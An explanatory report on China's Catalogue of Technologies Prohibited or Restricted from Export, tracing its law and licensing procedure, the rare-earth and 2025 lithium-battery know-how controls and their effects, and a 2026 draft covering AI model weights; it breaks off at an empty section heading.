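# China's restrictions on exporting leading technologies as a precedent for AI model weights

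## What does China's technology export catalogue control, and how?

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (the Catalogue) is a government list of know-how that nobody may export from China, or that exporters need a licence to export. It covers knowledge of how to make or process things, not the finished products. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology issue the list. They have used it to limit the export of methods for processing rare earths and making battery materials, fields that Chinese firms dominate. On 16 October 2026 they published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies, including the weights of the largest AI models.

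One possible answer is that Beijing restricts a technology once China leads in it, meaning that foreign firms cannot match the Chinese technology at similar cost or quality. Judging that answer requires some knowledge of the law, because China runs several export control systems side by side, and each restricts exports differently.

### The law behind the list

The Catalogue rests on the Foreign Trade Law, which China's legislature adopted in 1994 and last revised in December 2025. The current text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国对外贸易法* (2025), took effect on 1 March 2026. It allows goods and technology to cross the border freely unless a law or regulation provides otherwise. Article 18 lists twelve grounds for a ban or restriction. The first is national security, and others include conserving exhaustible natural resources and establishing or speeding up the development of a particular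 domestic industry. The twelfth covers any other case of need. According to Geopolitechs' *Strengthening Legal Toolkit for International Economic Confrontation*, this ground is new and, unlike the older residual clauses, requires no link to a specific statute or treaty. Under Article 20, MOFCOM draws up the lists with other ministries. With the approval of the State Council (China's cabinet), it may also temporarily ban or restrict an unlisted technology.

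The Catalogue opens with the grounds for controlling a technology. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the 2023 edition by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists them as national security, the public interest and public morality; health and the environment; treaty obligations; and other cases under Chinese laws and regulations. The list does not name industrial advantage, though the reference to other laws leaves room for it. The stated grounds are therefore a poor guide to motive, because officials can list a technology without saying whether they are protecting security or a market position.

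The State Council filled in the detail in 2001 with its technology import and export regulations, China's State Council's *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例* (2001). They divide all technology into three classes:

- Prohibited technology may not leave China.
- Restricted technology may leave only with a licence.
- Free technology, meaning everything else, may leave without permission, but the exporter must register the contract. The authorities have three working days to issue the certificate, and the contract is valid whether or not they have done so.

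Free technology differs here from some freely traded goods, for which MOFCOM can require an automatic licence. Officials must grant this licence to anyone who applies before customs clearance. Since 16 October 2026, there has also been an interim duty to register listed technology with MOFCOM before exporting it. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this duty as applying to some transfers while the draft is pending.

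In CSET's translation, the prohibited class covers items as varied as silkworm breeding, Xuan paper, the acupuncture points for anaesthesia in cranial surgery, satellite encryption and the core engines of aircraft gas turbines. The restricted class is far longer and includes the artificial breeding of giant pandas.

### What counts as an export

Article 2 of the regulations defines export as moving technology from inside China to outside it through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. This includes the sale of patents and patent applications, patent licences, the transfer of technical secrets, technical services, and other forms of transfer. The law firm Clifford Chance concludes in *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* that almost any transfer abroad falls within this definition.

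Technology can be exported without being sold. A Chinese manufacturer that builds a plant overseas and uses its own process there is exporting technology, even if it owns the plant outright and no money changes hands for the process. New State Council rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. According to *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, a review by the law firm Zhong Lun, the rules explicitly cover licensing, technical services and technology that an investor contributes in return for shares. They also set up a national security review for investments that involve sensitive technology.

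People can also take know-how abroad, and the government has begun to address this. A State Council order in force since 15 September 2026 allows officials to stop Chinese citizens who have broken the export control or technology export rules from leaving the country, if the violation may endanger industrial or technological security. A legal commentary in Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center's weekly trade bulletin, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), notes that possible harm is enough for an exit ban and that the order sets no limit on the ban's length.

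### How an exporter gets a licence

*禁止出口限制出口技术管理办法* (2009), which China's Ministry of Commerce issued jointly with another ministry, sets the procedure for exporting restricted technology. Provincial officials decide in two stages whether to allow an export.

The exporter applies to the commerce department of its province. If the technology is a state secret, it must pass a separate secrecy review before the exporter applies. Within five working days, the commerce department forwards the application to the provincial science department, which has 15 working days to have experts review the technology. The commerce department does its own trade review. The two departments must reach a decision within 30 working days of the application.

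If officials approve the application, the exporter receives a letter of intent, valid for three years. Until it has that letter, it may not hold substantive negotiations with a foreign partner or make any binding promise. After signing a contract, the exporter submits it with a list of the technical documents and proof of the parties' legal status. Officials then have another 15 working days to check that the contract is genuine and grant or refuse the licence. The contract takes effect only on the date of the licence, and if the exporter later changes what it is transferring, it must start the application process again. According to the law firm Covington, the applicant must be an entity registered in China, so a foreign company has to apply through a Chinese subsidiary or an export agent.

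On paper, the state needs at most 45 working days, or about nine weeks, not counting the negotiation between steps. The order of the steps matters more than their length, because requiring approval before negotiation lets officials stop a deal before the foreign side has seen anything of substance.

Reviewers apply six criteria, three in a trade review and three in a technical review. The trade review considers whether the export fits China's foreign trade policy and promotes exports, whether it fits industrial export policy and helps the economy, and whether it is consistent with China's international commitments. The technical review considers whether it endangers national security, whether it fits science policy and promotes technical progress, and whether it fits industrial technology policy and helps China produce large industrial equipment and high-technology goods. Only one of the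 six criteria concerns national security. Licensing under the Catalogue is therefore well suited to selective release, because officials can approve the export of a process where it brings orders for Chinese equipment and refuse it where it would only equip a competitor.

JETRO's *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a study by a law firm for Japan's trade promotion agency, found that China's commerce ministry had published no figures on licence applications and no cases of punishment. Exporting a prohibited technology, or a restricted one without a licence, can amount to smuggling, illegal business operation or leaking state secrets. If the violation is not a crime, officials can confiscate the proceeds and fine the exporter one to five times that amount. Under the revised Foreign Trade Law, they can also bar an offender from the trade concerned for one to three years.

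### A magnet, a machine and a recipe

The Catalogue does not apply to products, including rare-earth magnets. MOFCOM regulates ordinary goods through a separate annual list with its own licences. The 2026 edition of that list expanded its rare-earth section with finer categories for the medium and heavy elements, according to China Briefing's *China Export License Management Goods Catalogue 2025 vs. 2026 Comparison* (2026). Controls on goods limit who can buy them, but they do not stop a foreign firm from learning to make the same goods, and a shortage may give the firm a reason to try.

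The machine that makes the magnet is also a good, though its design contains some know-how. In October 2025, MOFCOM and the customs administration announced controls on certain rare-earth equipment (Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报*, 2025). These controls fall under the dual-use regime, a separate system for items with both civilian and military uses.

The Catalogue does apply to the recipe, which is the know-how about the alloy's composition and the steps and settings that turn it into a working magnet. Entry 083201J prohibits the export of technology for preparing samarium-cobalt, neodymium and cerium magnets, along with other rare-earth processes. The first two digits of the code give the year the ministries listed the technology (2008), and the next two give the industry (non-ferrous metals). The J stands for *jinzhi*, or prohibited; restricted entries end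 in X, for *xianzhi*.

The dual-use regime can also cover production know-how. It rests on the Export Control Law (National People's Congress, *中华人民共和国出口管制法*, 2020), which applies to goods, technology and services, and expressly to related technical data. In October 2025 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) used the law to control rare-earth technology (*公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定*, 2025). That announcement covered the making of the same three kinds of magnet and listed the forms this knowledge takes: design drawings, process specifications and parameters, machining programs, and simulation data.

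One recipe can therefore fall within both systems. JETRO interprets the rules as then requiring only a dual-use licence, since both the technology regulations and the notices that publish the Catalogue refer dual-use technology to export control. A comparison drawn from JETRO's study shows that the two licences differ in most respects.

| | Catalogue licence | Dual-use licence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Foreign Trade Law and technology regulations | Export Control Law and dual-use regulations |
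| What counts as export | Transfer from inside China to outside | The same, plus supply by Chinese citizens or organisations to foreign ones |
| Who decides | Provincial commerce and science departments | MOFCOM, on papers filed through the province |
| Time limit | 30 working days, then 15 | 45 working days, with no limit for some cases of major national interest |
| What reviewers weigh | Trade, industrial and science policy; national security | Security and national interests, destination, end user and end use, among other factors |
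| How long it lasts | One contract | Up to one year for a single licence, three for a general one |
| Fine for exporting without it | 1 to 5 times the illegal income | 5 to 10 times the illegal income, or RMB 500,000 to 3 million where that income is small |

The dual-use regime is the stricter of the two, and its controls extend to the item's final user. Under the Export Control Law, an engineer who explains a controlled process to a foreign visitor in Shanghai may have supplied it to a foreigner. The technology regulations, as worded, would not treat this as an export because the technology has not yet left China. The Catalogue is broader, however, because officials can add a technology to it without showing any military use.

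### Revisions since 2001

The ministries used to revise the Catalogue rarely but have recently changed it more often. The law firm Fieldfisher dates the first export list to 2001 and its first two revisions to 2008 and 2020. JETRO counts the July 2025 change as the fourth.

| Date | Change | Entries afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | First export list | – |
| 2008 | Revised list | – |
| August 2020 | Revision; AI entries join the restricted class | 164 |
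| December 2023 | 34 deleted, 4 added, 37 modified | 134 |
| July 2025 | 3 deleted, 1 added, 1 modified | 132 |
| October 2026 (draft) | 40 proposed additions | – |

According to Covington, the 2023 revision removed six prohibited and 28 restricted technologies and added one prohibited and three restricted ones. *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited from Export and Restricted for Export* (2024), an entry in the International Energy Agency's policy database, lists 24 prohibited and 110 restricted technologies after the revision, which implies 29 and 135 before it. JETRO reports that in July 2025 the ministries removed three entries on building techniques and added one on battery cathode materials, which implies a new total of 132. The draft of October 2026 would add 14 prohibitions and 26 restrictions, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export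 controls* (2026).

The number of entries in the Catalogue fell by almost a fifth between 2020 and 2025, the same years in which it became known abroad as an instrument of pressure. But the count is a weak measure of strictness, because one entry may cover a single kind of paper while another covers a whole industry's processes. Some of the most important changes, including the one to rare earths in 2023, are also among the 37 modifications, which did not change the total. The timing of the revisions is more informative. Twelve years passed between the revisions of 2008 and 2020, while the draft of October 2026 came 15 months after the revision before it.

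### The AI terms

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports that the draft's restricted class would include models with 2 trillion parameters or more, as well as models with certain world-leading capabilities. In an open-weight release, a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. With API (application programming interface) access, customers send requests to a model on its owner's servers and receive answers, but never the weights. The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but leaves out API access, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*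 (2026). A frontier model is one of the most capable in the world at a given time. Which models count as frontier changes as newer ones appear, but a threshold of 2 trillion parameters would stay the same until the ministries amend it.

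## What rare-earth know-how did China keep at home, and did it work?

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Several of them go into the strong magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. China has prohibited the export of its main techniques for separating these metals since at least 2008, so the ban has had time to show effects. Some mining has moved abroad since then, but most refining and magnet making has stayed in China. The ban is one possible reason, and another is that Chinese magnet makers had lower costs.

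### From ore to magnet

Turning ore into a magnet takes five steps: mining, concentration, separation, metal making, and the making of alloys and magnets.

Miners dig many rare earths out of hard rock. In southern China they also mine clays rich in the scarcer heavy elements, such as dysprosium and terbium. The metals stick to the clay as ions (charged atoms), and miners wash them out, or leach them, with a salt solution.

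Concentration removes the worthless rock. The usual methods, according to a teaching text from South China Normal University, sort the minerals by weight, flotation, and response to magnetic and electric fields. Workers then dissolve the concentrate in acid or alkali, add oxalic acid to make the rare earths settle out as a solid, and heat that solid to get a mixture of oxides. Some plants roast the ore first. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署公告 2025 年第 56 号* (2025) describes roasting kilns up to 80 metres long, with linings that withstand concentrated sulphuric acid and hydrofluoric acid.

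Separation splits the mixture into single elements. This is difficult because the ions carry the same charge and differ only slightly in size, so they react almost identically. Most plants use solvent extraction, in which they stir a watery solution of the metals with an oily liquid containing an extractant, a chemical that binds some elements slightly more strongly than others. When the two liquids settle into layers, the metals in the oily layer include a slightly higher share of one element than before. The plant repeats this until the product is pure enough. According to the teaching text, a high-purity product takes more than 20 successive and parallel extractions, and finished oxides are typically 99.9% to 99.99% pure.

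A simplified calculation shows why small errors matter. Suppose a mixture starts with equal amounts of two elements, and each extraction multiplies the ratio between them by a factor β. After n extractions, the ratio is βⁿ and the purity is βⁿ / (1 + βⁿ). If β is 1.5, 20 extractions give a ratio of about 3,300 to 1 and a purity of 99.97%. If poor settings reduce β to 1.3, the ratio falls to about 190 to 1 and the purity to 99.5%, which is too low for many buyers. A real plant is harder to control because liquids flow in both directions through a long row of tanks, and a change in one tank affects all the others.

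Metal makers then turn the oxide into metal, usually by passing an electric current through a molten salt. To make the most common type of magnet, manufacturers melt neodymium with iron and boron, grind the alloy to a fine powder, line up the grains in a magnetic field, press them into shape and heat them until they fuse. The powder oxidises easily, and the magnet's strength depends on the grain size and the heating schedule. As Geopolitechs explains, a little dysprosium helps the magnet stay magnetic at high temperatures.

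A manual can record the ingredients and the order of the steps, but it is much harder to write down how an experienced operator recognises a fault and decides which setting to change. A December 2023 Reuters report in The Hindu said that Western companies had struggled to deploy solvent extraction, partly because of its technical complexity. Chinese officials seem to have understood where the difficulty lies, since their 2008 list covered the "parameters" of the separation process as well as the process itself, and their 2025 controls extended to setting up, adjusting and repairing production lines.

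### What changed in December 2023

The ministries published a revised Catalogue on 21 December 2023. The table compares its rare-earth entries, in CSET's translation, with those in the 2008 edition from China's Ministry of Commerce.

| Technique | 2008 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaching clay deposits | Prohibited | Restricted |
| Other mining, concentration and smelting | Not listed | Restricted |
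| Making extractants | Prohibited | Restricted |
| Separation by solvent extraction | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Making rare-earth metals | Not named | Prohibited |
| Making rare-earth alloys | Prohibited, along with products made from them | Prohibited |
| Making samarium-cobalt, neodymium and cerium magnets | Not named | Prohibited |
| Adding rare earths to other metals | Prohibited | Restricted |
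| Making rare-earth calcium oxyborate, a laser crystal | Not listed | Prohibited |

The ban on separation technology was at least 15 years old when news reports such as *China bans export of rare earth processing technologies* presented it as new. The 2008 entry listed "multi-outlet" extraction, in which one row of tanks yields several products, and any process for extracting a single rare earth at a purity of 99% or more.

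The main addition in 2023 was magnet technology, according to *中国における「輸出禁止・輸出制限技術リスト」の施行について* (2023), an analysis by the Japanese export control organisation CISTEC. Even this was a smaller change than it appears, since the 2008 list already covered products made from rare-earth alloys, and a neodymium magnet is arguably one of them. The trade publication Fastmarkets reported in *China adds technology, machinery for rare earth magnet production* that the listing formalised long-standing restrictions on magnet technology and machinery. Constantine Karayannopoulos, former chief executive of the Canadian rare-earth company Neo Performance Materials, told Reuters that the announcement only made official what everyone already knew.

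Chinese experts interviewed by Global Times, a state-run newspaper, took the same view, saying that China had always regulated these exports and that foreign concern had no factual basis. They had an interest in playing down the change, but Fastmarkets and Karayannopoulos had no obvious reason to.

The 2008 list banned companies from exporting leaching methods and extractant recipes, but under the 2023 list they could apply for a licence. Part of this change may date from the August 2020 revision. The ministries kept the outright ban for the middle and later steps of the chain, from separation to magnets.

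The 2023 revision therefore extended and clarified an old ban. This matters when comparing China's restrictions with its market position at the time, because the restrictions began before the revision. Those on separation technology date from 2008 or earlier. Officials restricted magnet technology informally before formally listing it, so that restriction may have begun years before the listing date.

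### How strong was China's position?

China had a larger share of rare-earth processing and refining than of mining. In 2022 it mined nearly 70% of the world's rare earths, down from about 90% ten years earlier, according to press and government figures that CISTEC collected. It had nearly 85% of the world's processing capacity in 2022, and Reuters put its share of refined output at 90% in 2023. Japan's economy ministry estimated that almost all refining of heavy rare earths took place in China.

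Chinese companies made 84% of the world's neodymium magnets and Japanese companies 15%. For samarium-cobalt magnets, which tolerate more heat, China's share was over 90% and Japan's under 10%. The Japanese ministry also said China was the only country that could do every step at home, from mining to finished magnets.

These shares reflect different kinds of lead. In magnets, China led on cost and scale. Japanese companies could also make good magnets, but Chinese companies made them more cheaply and were investing in larger plants. The ministry expected Japan's share of the magnet market to fall below 10% by 2025. A foreign company that wanted magnet know-how could still, in principle, look for it in Japan, but almost nobody outside China could provide know-how in heavy rare-earth refining.

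### The controls of 2025

In April 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) began to control the metals themselves. *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) placed seven medium and heavy rare earths (samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium) under the dual-use regime, so exporters needed a licence. Sales did not stop altogether. The magnet maker JL MAG reportedly received a licence in June, according to Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures.

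On 9 October 2025, MOFCOM went much further and announced controls on nearly every part of the industry. Two of the announcements concerned goods. No. 57 added five elements: holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium. No. 56 covered ores, extractants and more than 20 types of equipment and components, including centrifugal extractors, mixing tanks of 0.5 to 14.2 cubic metres, and even the motors that drive the stirrers in certain reactors.

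Announcement No. 62 covered rare-earth technology, from mining to the recycling of old magnets. The Catalogue already listed some of this technology (JETRO, 2026), but the new rule was wider. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs concluded that it brought almost all rare-earth technology under control. The rule treated sharing know-how through patent licences, joint research, employment or consulting as an export. Chinese citizens and companies would also have needed a licence to give material help to any rare-earth mine, refinery, magnet plant or recycling plant abroad. A catch-all clause extended the licence requirement to unlisted goods, technology and services if the exporter knew that they were going to such a plant.

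If JETRO is right that technologies covered by both No. 62 and the Catalogue need only a dual-use licence, No. 62 replaced an outright ban on exporting separation and magnet know-how with a system in which MOFCOM could approve individual transfers.

Announcement No. 61 applied to goods made outside China. It required foreign companies to obtain a Chinese licence before exporting certain magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets (blocks of material that chipmakers use to coat wafers) to any country other than China. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a translation of the rule, sets out three cases:

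- The product contains listed Chinese rare earths worth at least 0.1% of its value.
- A foreign plant made the product with technology for rare-earth mining, separation, metal making, magnet making or recycling.
- The product was originally made in China.

Under the 0.1% threshold, a motor module worth $10,000 would have needed a licence if its magnets contained $10 worth of Chinese dysprosium and terbium.

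The second case matters most for know-how, but its English versions differ. In CSET's wording, a product made with Chinese technology must also use Chinese rare earths to be covered. Geopolitechs interprets the rule as covering any listed product that a foreign plant makes with Chinese technology. Under that interpretation, a manufacturer using Australian ore and a Chinese process would have needed Beijing's permission to export its products, even long after acquiring the process. Geopolitechs compares this with the US foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to some foreign goods made with American technology.

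Under No. 61, officials would also, in principle, refuse licences for foreign military users and for companies on China's control lists, including subsidiaries at least 50% owned by those companies. They would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller or memory chips with at least 256 layers, or for developing AI with potential military uses. According to a source quoted by Geopolitechs, the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives.

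China had already tried something similar on a smaller scale. According to South Korean media reports cited by Geopolitechs, the Chinese government wrote to Korean manufacturers of batteries, displays, electric vehicles and other products after the April controls. It told them to stop exporting equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the US military and its contractors.

### The suspension

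The October measures were in force only briefly. Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to a truce when they met in South Korea, and on 7 November 2025 MOFCOM suspended No. 62, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement of the Ministry of Commerce 2025 No. 62* (2025). The suspension covered six announcements and was to last until 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China suspends some rare earths, lithium battery export control measures* (2025).

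On 9 November 2026, a day before the pause was due to end, MOFCOM extended it to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the ministry gave no further details and that the two governments were still negotiating a lasting trade deal. Global Trade Alert confirms that the extension covers the rules on technology and on foreign-made goods.

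| Control | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Know-how, from mining to magnets | In force |
| No. 18 (April 2025) | Seven medium and heavy rare earths | In force |
| No. 56 (October 2025) | Equipment, ores and extractants | Suspended one day before it was due to start |
| No. 57 (October 2025) | Five more elements | Suspended one day before it was due to start |
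| No. 61 (October 2025) | Goods traded outside China | Suspended; the rules on foreign-made goods never took effect |
| No. 62 (October 2025) | Technology and technical help | Suspended after about four weeks |

The truce did not affect the older controls. In November 2025, the law firm Pillsbury noted that China had announced no change to the April licensing rules and that its ban on exporting any dual-use item to US military users remained in effect. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that exporters of the seven elements still need a licence for each case. China's Ministry of Commerce has not suspended the Catalogue's rare-earth entries either. Its draft revision of October 2026 would also leave them unchanged, since it proposes additions only in AI, biomedicine and solar power.

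This leaves foreign companies close to where they were before October 2025. They can buy most rare earths, some under licence, but they cannot legally obtain China's separation or magnet technology. They also know which further controls MOFCOM has ready.

### Did the industry move abroad?

Rare-earth mining spread outside China to some extent. Output outside China roughly quadrupled in the seven years to 2022, to 90,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxide, according to Financial Times figures cited by CISTEC. China doubled its own output to 200,000 tonnes over the same period, adding more tonnes than the rest of the world combined. By these figures, China's share fell from about 82% to 69%. The 69% matches China's share of mining, so the tonnages probably measure mined material and not refined oxides.

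Much less refining moved abroad. The United States became the second-largest producer of rare earths but lacked refining plants, so it shipped raw material to China and bought back the processed products. In 2022 it was China's largest trading partner for both imports and exports of rare earths.

This contrast fits the ban, since the 2008 Catalogue covered separation but not ordinary hard-rock mining, and it was mining that spread. But separation also uses large amounts of acid, alkali and solvent and leaves waste that is expensive to treat, as the South China Normal University text explains. Many countries may have been content to leave that work to China. The ban also did not make foreign refining impossible, since some 10% to 15% of the world's refining took place outside China in 2022 and 2023.

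There is little sign that China's share of rare-earth refining has changed much since the 2023 revision. Global Rift put it at more than 90% in December 2026, about the same as the Reuters figure from three years earlier. Both figures are round, so several small plants could have opened outside China without changing them. Three years is also a short time in this industry. The International Energy Agency has estimated that countries usually need more than 15 years to go from discovering a mineral deposit to producing from it. Although a refinery can open without a new mine, a supply chain independent of China may well need one.

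National market shares also don't show how independent foreign plants are. A refinery in Europe or the United States that uses Chinese machines and Chinese maintenance engineers adds to foreign output but still depends on China. The October 2025 measures were aimed at this kind of dependence. If they return in January 2027, such a plant could need Chinese licences for replacement tanks, extractants and a repair engineer's visit. A plant with its own equipment and staff would be much less affected.

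Critics argue that export controls encourage the rivals they are meant to hold back. The American response since April 2025 gives this some support. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, lists several new US programmes for critical minerals in his essay *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*. He expects the United States to spend hundreds of billions of dollars duplicating part of the supply chain. He also argues that American controls on chipmaking equipment led China to develop alternatives faster, to the point that Chinese toolmakers now compete with American companies abroad. Chinese controls on rare earths could have the same effect.

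Yet Triolo expects China to keep its advantage for a long time. He predicts that the licensing system will constrain American policy towards China for a decade, and he dismisses some US officials' hope that America could greatly reduce its dependence in a year. He writes that all American missile guidance systems contain rare-earth magnets and that a replacement for the Chinese supply is still years away. These are informed judgements more than measurements, since Triolo gives no detailed calculation of the cost or the timescale and is a long-standing critic of American controls.

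Separating controls on goods from controls on know-how makes the two arguments easier to reconcile. A shortage of metals or magnets raises prices and alarms governments, which gives foreign companies a reason to build their own plants. The American programmes that Triolo describes followed the April 2025 controls on metals, which came 17 years after China listed separation technology. A ban on know-how creates no such shortage. It affects companies later, once they have decided to build and must work out the process for themselves.

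On this evidence, the ban probably helped China keep its dominance in refining, especially of heavy rare earths, where few foreign companies had the skills. It probably mattered less for magnets, because Japanese companies already knew how to make them and were becoming less competitive on cost. Nobody can say with confidence how many years the ban delayed foreign competitors, because low costs and other countries' reluctance to accept the pollution would have kept much of the industry in China anyway.

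## What battery and lithium know-how did China restrict in 2025, and with what effect?

On 15 July 2025, China began requiring licences to export the know-how behind its best iron-based battery materials and much of its lithium refining. The rule is easier to study than the rare-earth ban because it has an exact starting date and foreign companies were trying to obtain the technology at the time. It is also milder, because exporters may apply for permission and the main entry covers only recipes for materials that exceed certain measured thresholds.

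### How lithium gets into a battery

A lithium-ion battery works by moving lithium ions between two electrodes. The material of the positive electrode, or cathode, largely determines what the battery costs and how much energy it holds. One cathode material is lithium iron phosphate (LFP). LFP batteries are cheaper and safer than those with nickel or cobalt cathodes, and they account for more than half of global electric-vehicle demand, according to *Chinese restrictions threaten Europe's hopes of absorbing battery tech*, a comment by the German research institute MERICS. Their main weakness is that they hold less energy for their size, which shortens a car's range.

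To make the cathode powder, a manufacturer mixes iron phosphate with a lithium compound and a source of carbon, grinds the mixture, dries it and fires it in a kiln filled with inert gas. The carbon coats the grains and helps them conduct electricity. A jet mill then breaks up the lumps. The hard part is making a powder that packs tightly, because small grains charge quickly but leave gaps, while large grains fill the space but slow the lithium down. In *The Five Generations of LFP*, Kempaiah and Manore, two engineers at the battery company Zenfinity, call compaction density, which measures how tightly the powder packs, the most important number on an LFP specification sheet.

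Lithium comes from rock or brine. Refiners heat spodumene, a lithium-bearing rock, to about 1,000°C, treat it with sulphuric acid and wash the lithium out with water. They then remove impurities and add sodium carbonate to make lithium carbonate. To make lithium hydroxide, they instead add sodium hydroxide, chill the liquid so that sodium sulphate crystallises out, and evaporate the rest.

Operators traditionally concentrate brine by leaving it in ponds for months. In a newer method, they pump it through a sorbent, a solid that takes up lithium and lets most other salts pass. Water then washes the lithium off, and membranes concentrate it.

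### From the January draft to the July rule

The ministries published a draft on 2 January 2025 and took comments until 1 February, according to CISTEC's *中国における EV 用電池正極材料等の製造技術等の輸出規制について* (2025). The final version, Announcement No. 28, took effect the day it was published.

China's July 2025 catalogue revision added one entry to the restricted class, 252604X, which covers technology for making battery cathode materials. These are lithium iron phosphate (LFP), a higher-voltage variant with added manganese (LMFP), and the raw materials for both. The table compares the draft from China's Ministry of Commerce with the final text, as translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) and IP March's *China Revised Catalogue Of Technologies Prohibited Or Restricted From Export Again* (2025).

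| Measurement | Draft, January 2025 | Final, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LFP: density of pressed powder | At least 2.58 g/cc at 300 MPa | At least 2.58 g/cc at 220 MPa |
| LFP: capacity | At least 160 mAh/g | Same |
| LFP: first-cycle efficiency | At least 97% | Same |
| LMFP: density of pressed powder | At least 2.38 g/cc at 300 MPa | At least 2.38 g/cc at 220 MPa |
| LMFP: capacity | At least 155 mAh/g | Same |
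| LMFP: first-cycle efficiency | At least 90% | At least 95% |
| LMFP: average voltage | At least 3.85 V | Same |
| LMFP: capacity kept at faster discharge | At least 97% and 95% at two set rates | Dropped |
| Iron phosphate: density after tapping | Above 2.1 g/cc | Above 1.2 g/cc |
| Iron phosphate: magnetic impurities | Below 10 parts per billion | Same |

Capacity is the charge that a gram of material delivers when the battery discharges slowly, over about ten hours. The theoretical maximum for LFP is about 170 mAh/g, so 160 mAh/g is close to the limit. First-cycle efficiency is the share of the first charge that is recovered on the first discharge.

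The consultancy Project Blue concluded in *China restricts export of battery cathode material and lithium extraction technologies* (2025) that the changes to the draft widened the rule. This is true for iron phosphate, where the lower minimum density brings in many more products. For LFP, the lower test pressure narrowed the rule, because powder packs less tightly at 220 MPa than at 300 MPa, so fewer recipes reach 2.58 g/cc. The effect on LMFP is unclear, since the ministries raised the minimum efficiency but dropped the tests at faster discharge.

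The rule also added five groups of lithium processes to an existing entry on non-ferrous metals:

- making lithium carbonate from spodumene, including purification, reuse of the leftover liquid and automatic control of continuous production
- making lithium hydroxide from spodumene, including freezing out sodium, crystallisation and drying
- making lithium metal and its alloys by electrolysis, distillation and rolling
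- extracting lithium from brine, including the making of aluminium-, titanium- and manganese-based sorbents
- purifying lithium solutions by ion exchange, membranes and electrodialysis.

None of these has a performance threshold, so as worded the rule applies to old refining processes as well as new ones. However, the steps listed for spodumene begin after the rock has been heated and treated with acid. The draft's brine item referred to "direct" extraction from raw brine, while the final heading refers to extracting lithium from brine.

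The last change concerned gallium, a metal that chipmakers use. It occurs in small amounts in the liquid from which refiners make alumina, the raw material for aluminium. The Catalogue already restricted one way of recovering it, the "dissolution method". The new wording, which is the same in the draft and the final text, covers ion exchange, resins and similar methods.

### A worked example

Suppose a Chinese company owns recipes for two LFP powders. Both powders have a capacity of 160 mAh/g and a first-cycle efficiency of 97%. Under 220 MPa, the older powder reaches a density of 2.45 g/cc and the newer one 2.65 g/cc. The newer powder's density is realistic. The Chinese cathode maker Lopal announced a density of 2.65 g/cc for its fourth-generation powder in April 2024, according to Argus' *China's Lopal starts first Indonesian LFP battery plant* (2024), which doesn't give the test pressure.

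A cubic centimetre of the older powder stores 2.45 × 160 = 392 mAh, and the same volume of the newer powder stores 2.65 × 160 = 424 mAh, about 8% more. The company only has to register the contract if it licenses the older cathode recipe to a foreign manufacturer, but it needs a government licence to do the same with the newer one.

A recipe is restricted only if it meets all three conditions, so one with a density of 2.57 g/cc would not be restricted. The test pressure also affects whether a recipe is covered. A powder that reached 2.60 g/cc at 300 MPa but only 2.54 g/cc at 220 MPa would have been restricted under the draft but is not restricted under the final text.

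According to Project Blue, the restrictions cover know-how for late third-generation and fourth-generation LFP materials, but not earlier ones. In July 2025, only a few leading Chinese companies could reliably mass-produce the fourth generation. Western buyers mostly wanted cheaper grades at the time, so Project Blue expected little immediate effect on them, but a larger one as their requirements rose.

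The entry also restricts know-how for making the raw materials, and it covers iron phosphate with a tapped density of only 1.2 g/cc or more. A foreign manufacturer could therefore obtain an older cathode recipe without a Chinese licence but still have to buy its iron phosphate or work out how to make it.

The threshold now restricts only the best recipes. If Chinese companies make denser powder their standard product, the threshold will restrict ordinary recipes too, unless the ministries raise it.

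### China's lead and the official reasons

When the rule came in, China led in both the volume and quality of LFP cathode material. According to Project Blue, Chinese companies made nearly 90% of the world's supply and held nearly 60% of the patents. China was also the only country with a complete large-scale supply chain.

China's lead varied considerably across the technologies covered by the July rule. It was smaller in lithium refining than in cathodes. China had 60% of the world's lithium processing capacity and imported more than half of the material it processed. Project Blue describes China as one of a few countries with the full engineering skills, so a foreign company could look elsewhere. In sorbents, China's lead was closer to its lead in cathodes. China was the largest producer, and Western rivals had not yet started commercial production, according to Reuters' *Chinese lithium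 company halts tech exports as trade tensions build* (2025).

On the day of the announcement, MOFCOM gave its reasons in a question-and-answer statement, which Geopolitechs translated in *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). A spokesperson said that cathode technologies were increasingly used in unnamed "sensitive sectors" and that listing them would help balance development and security. For lithium and gallium, the ministry said only that the changes reflected recent technological developments. It said the overall aim was to protect national economic security and development interests while promoting international cooperation.

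### Later controls on battery goods

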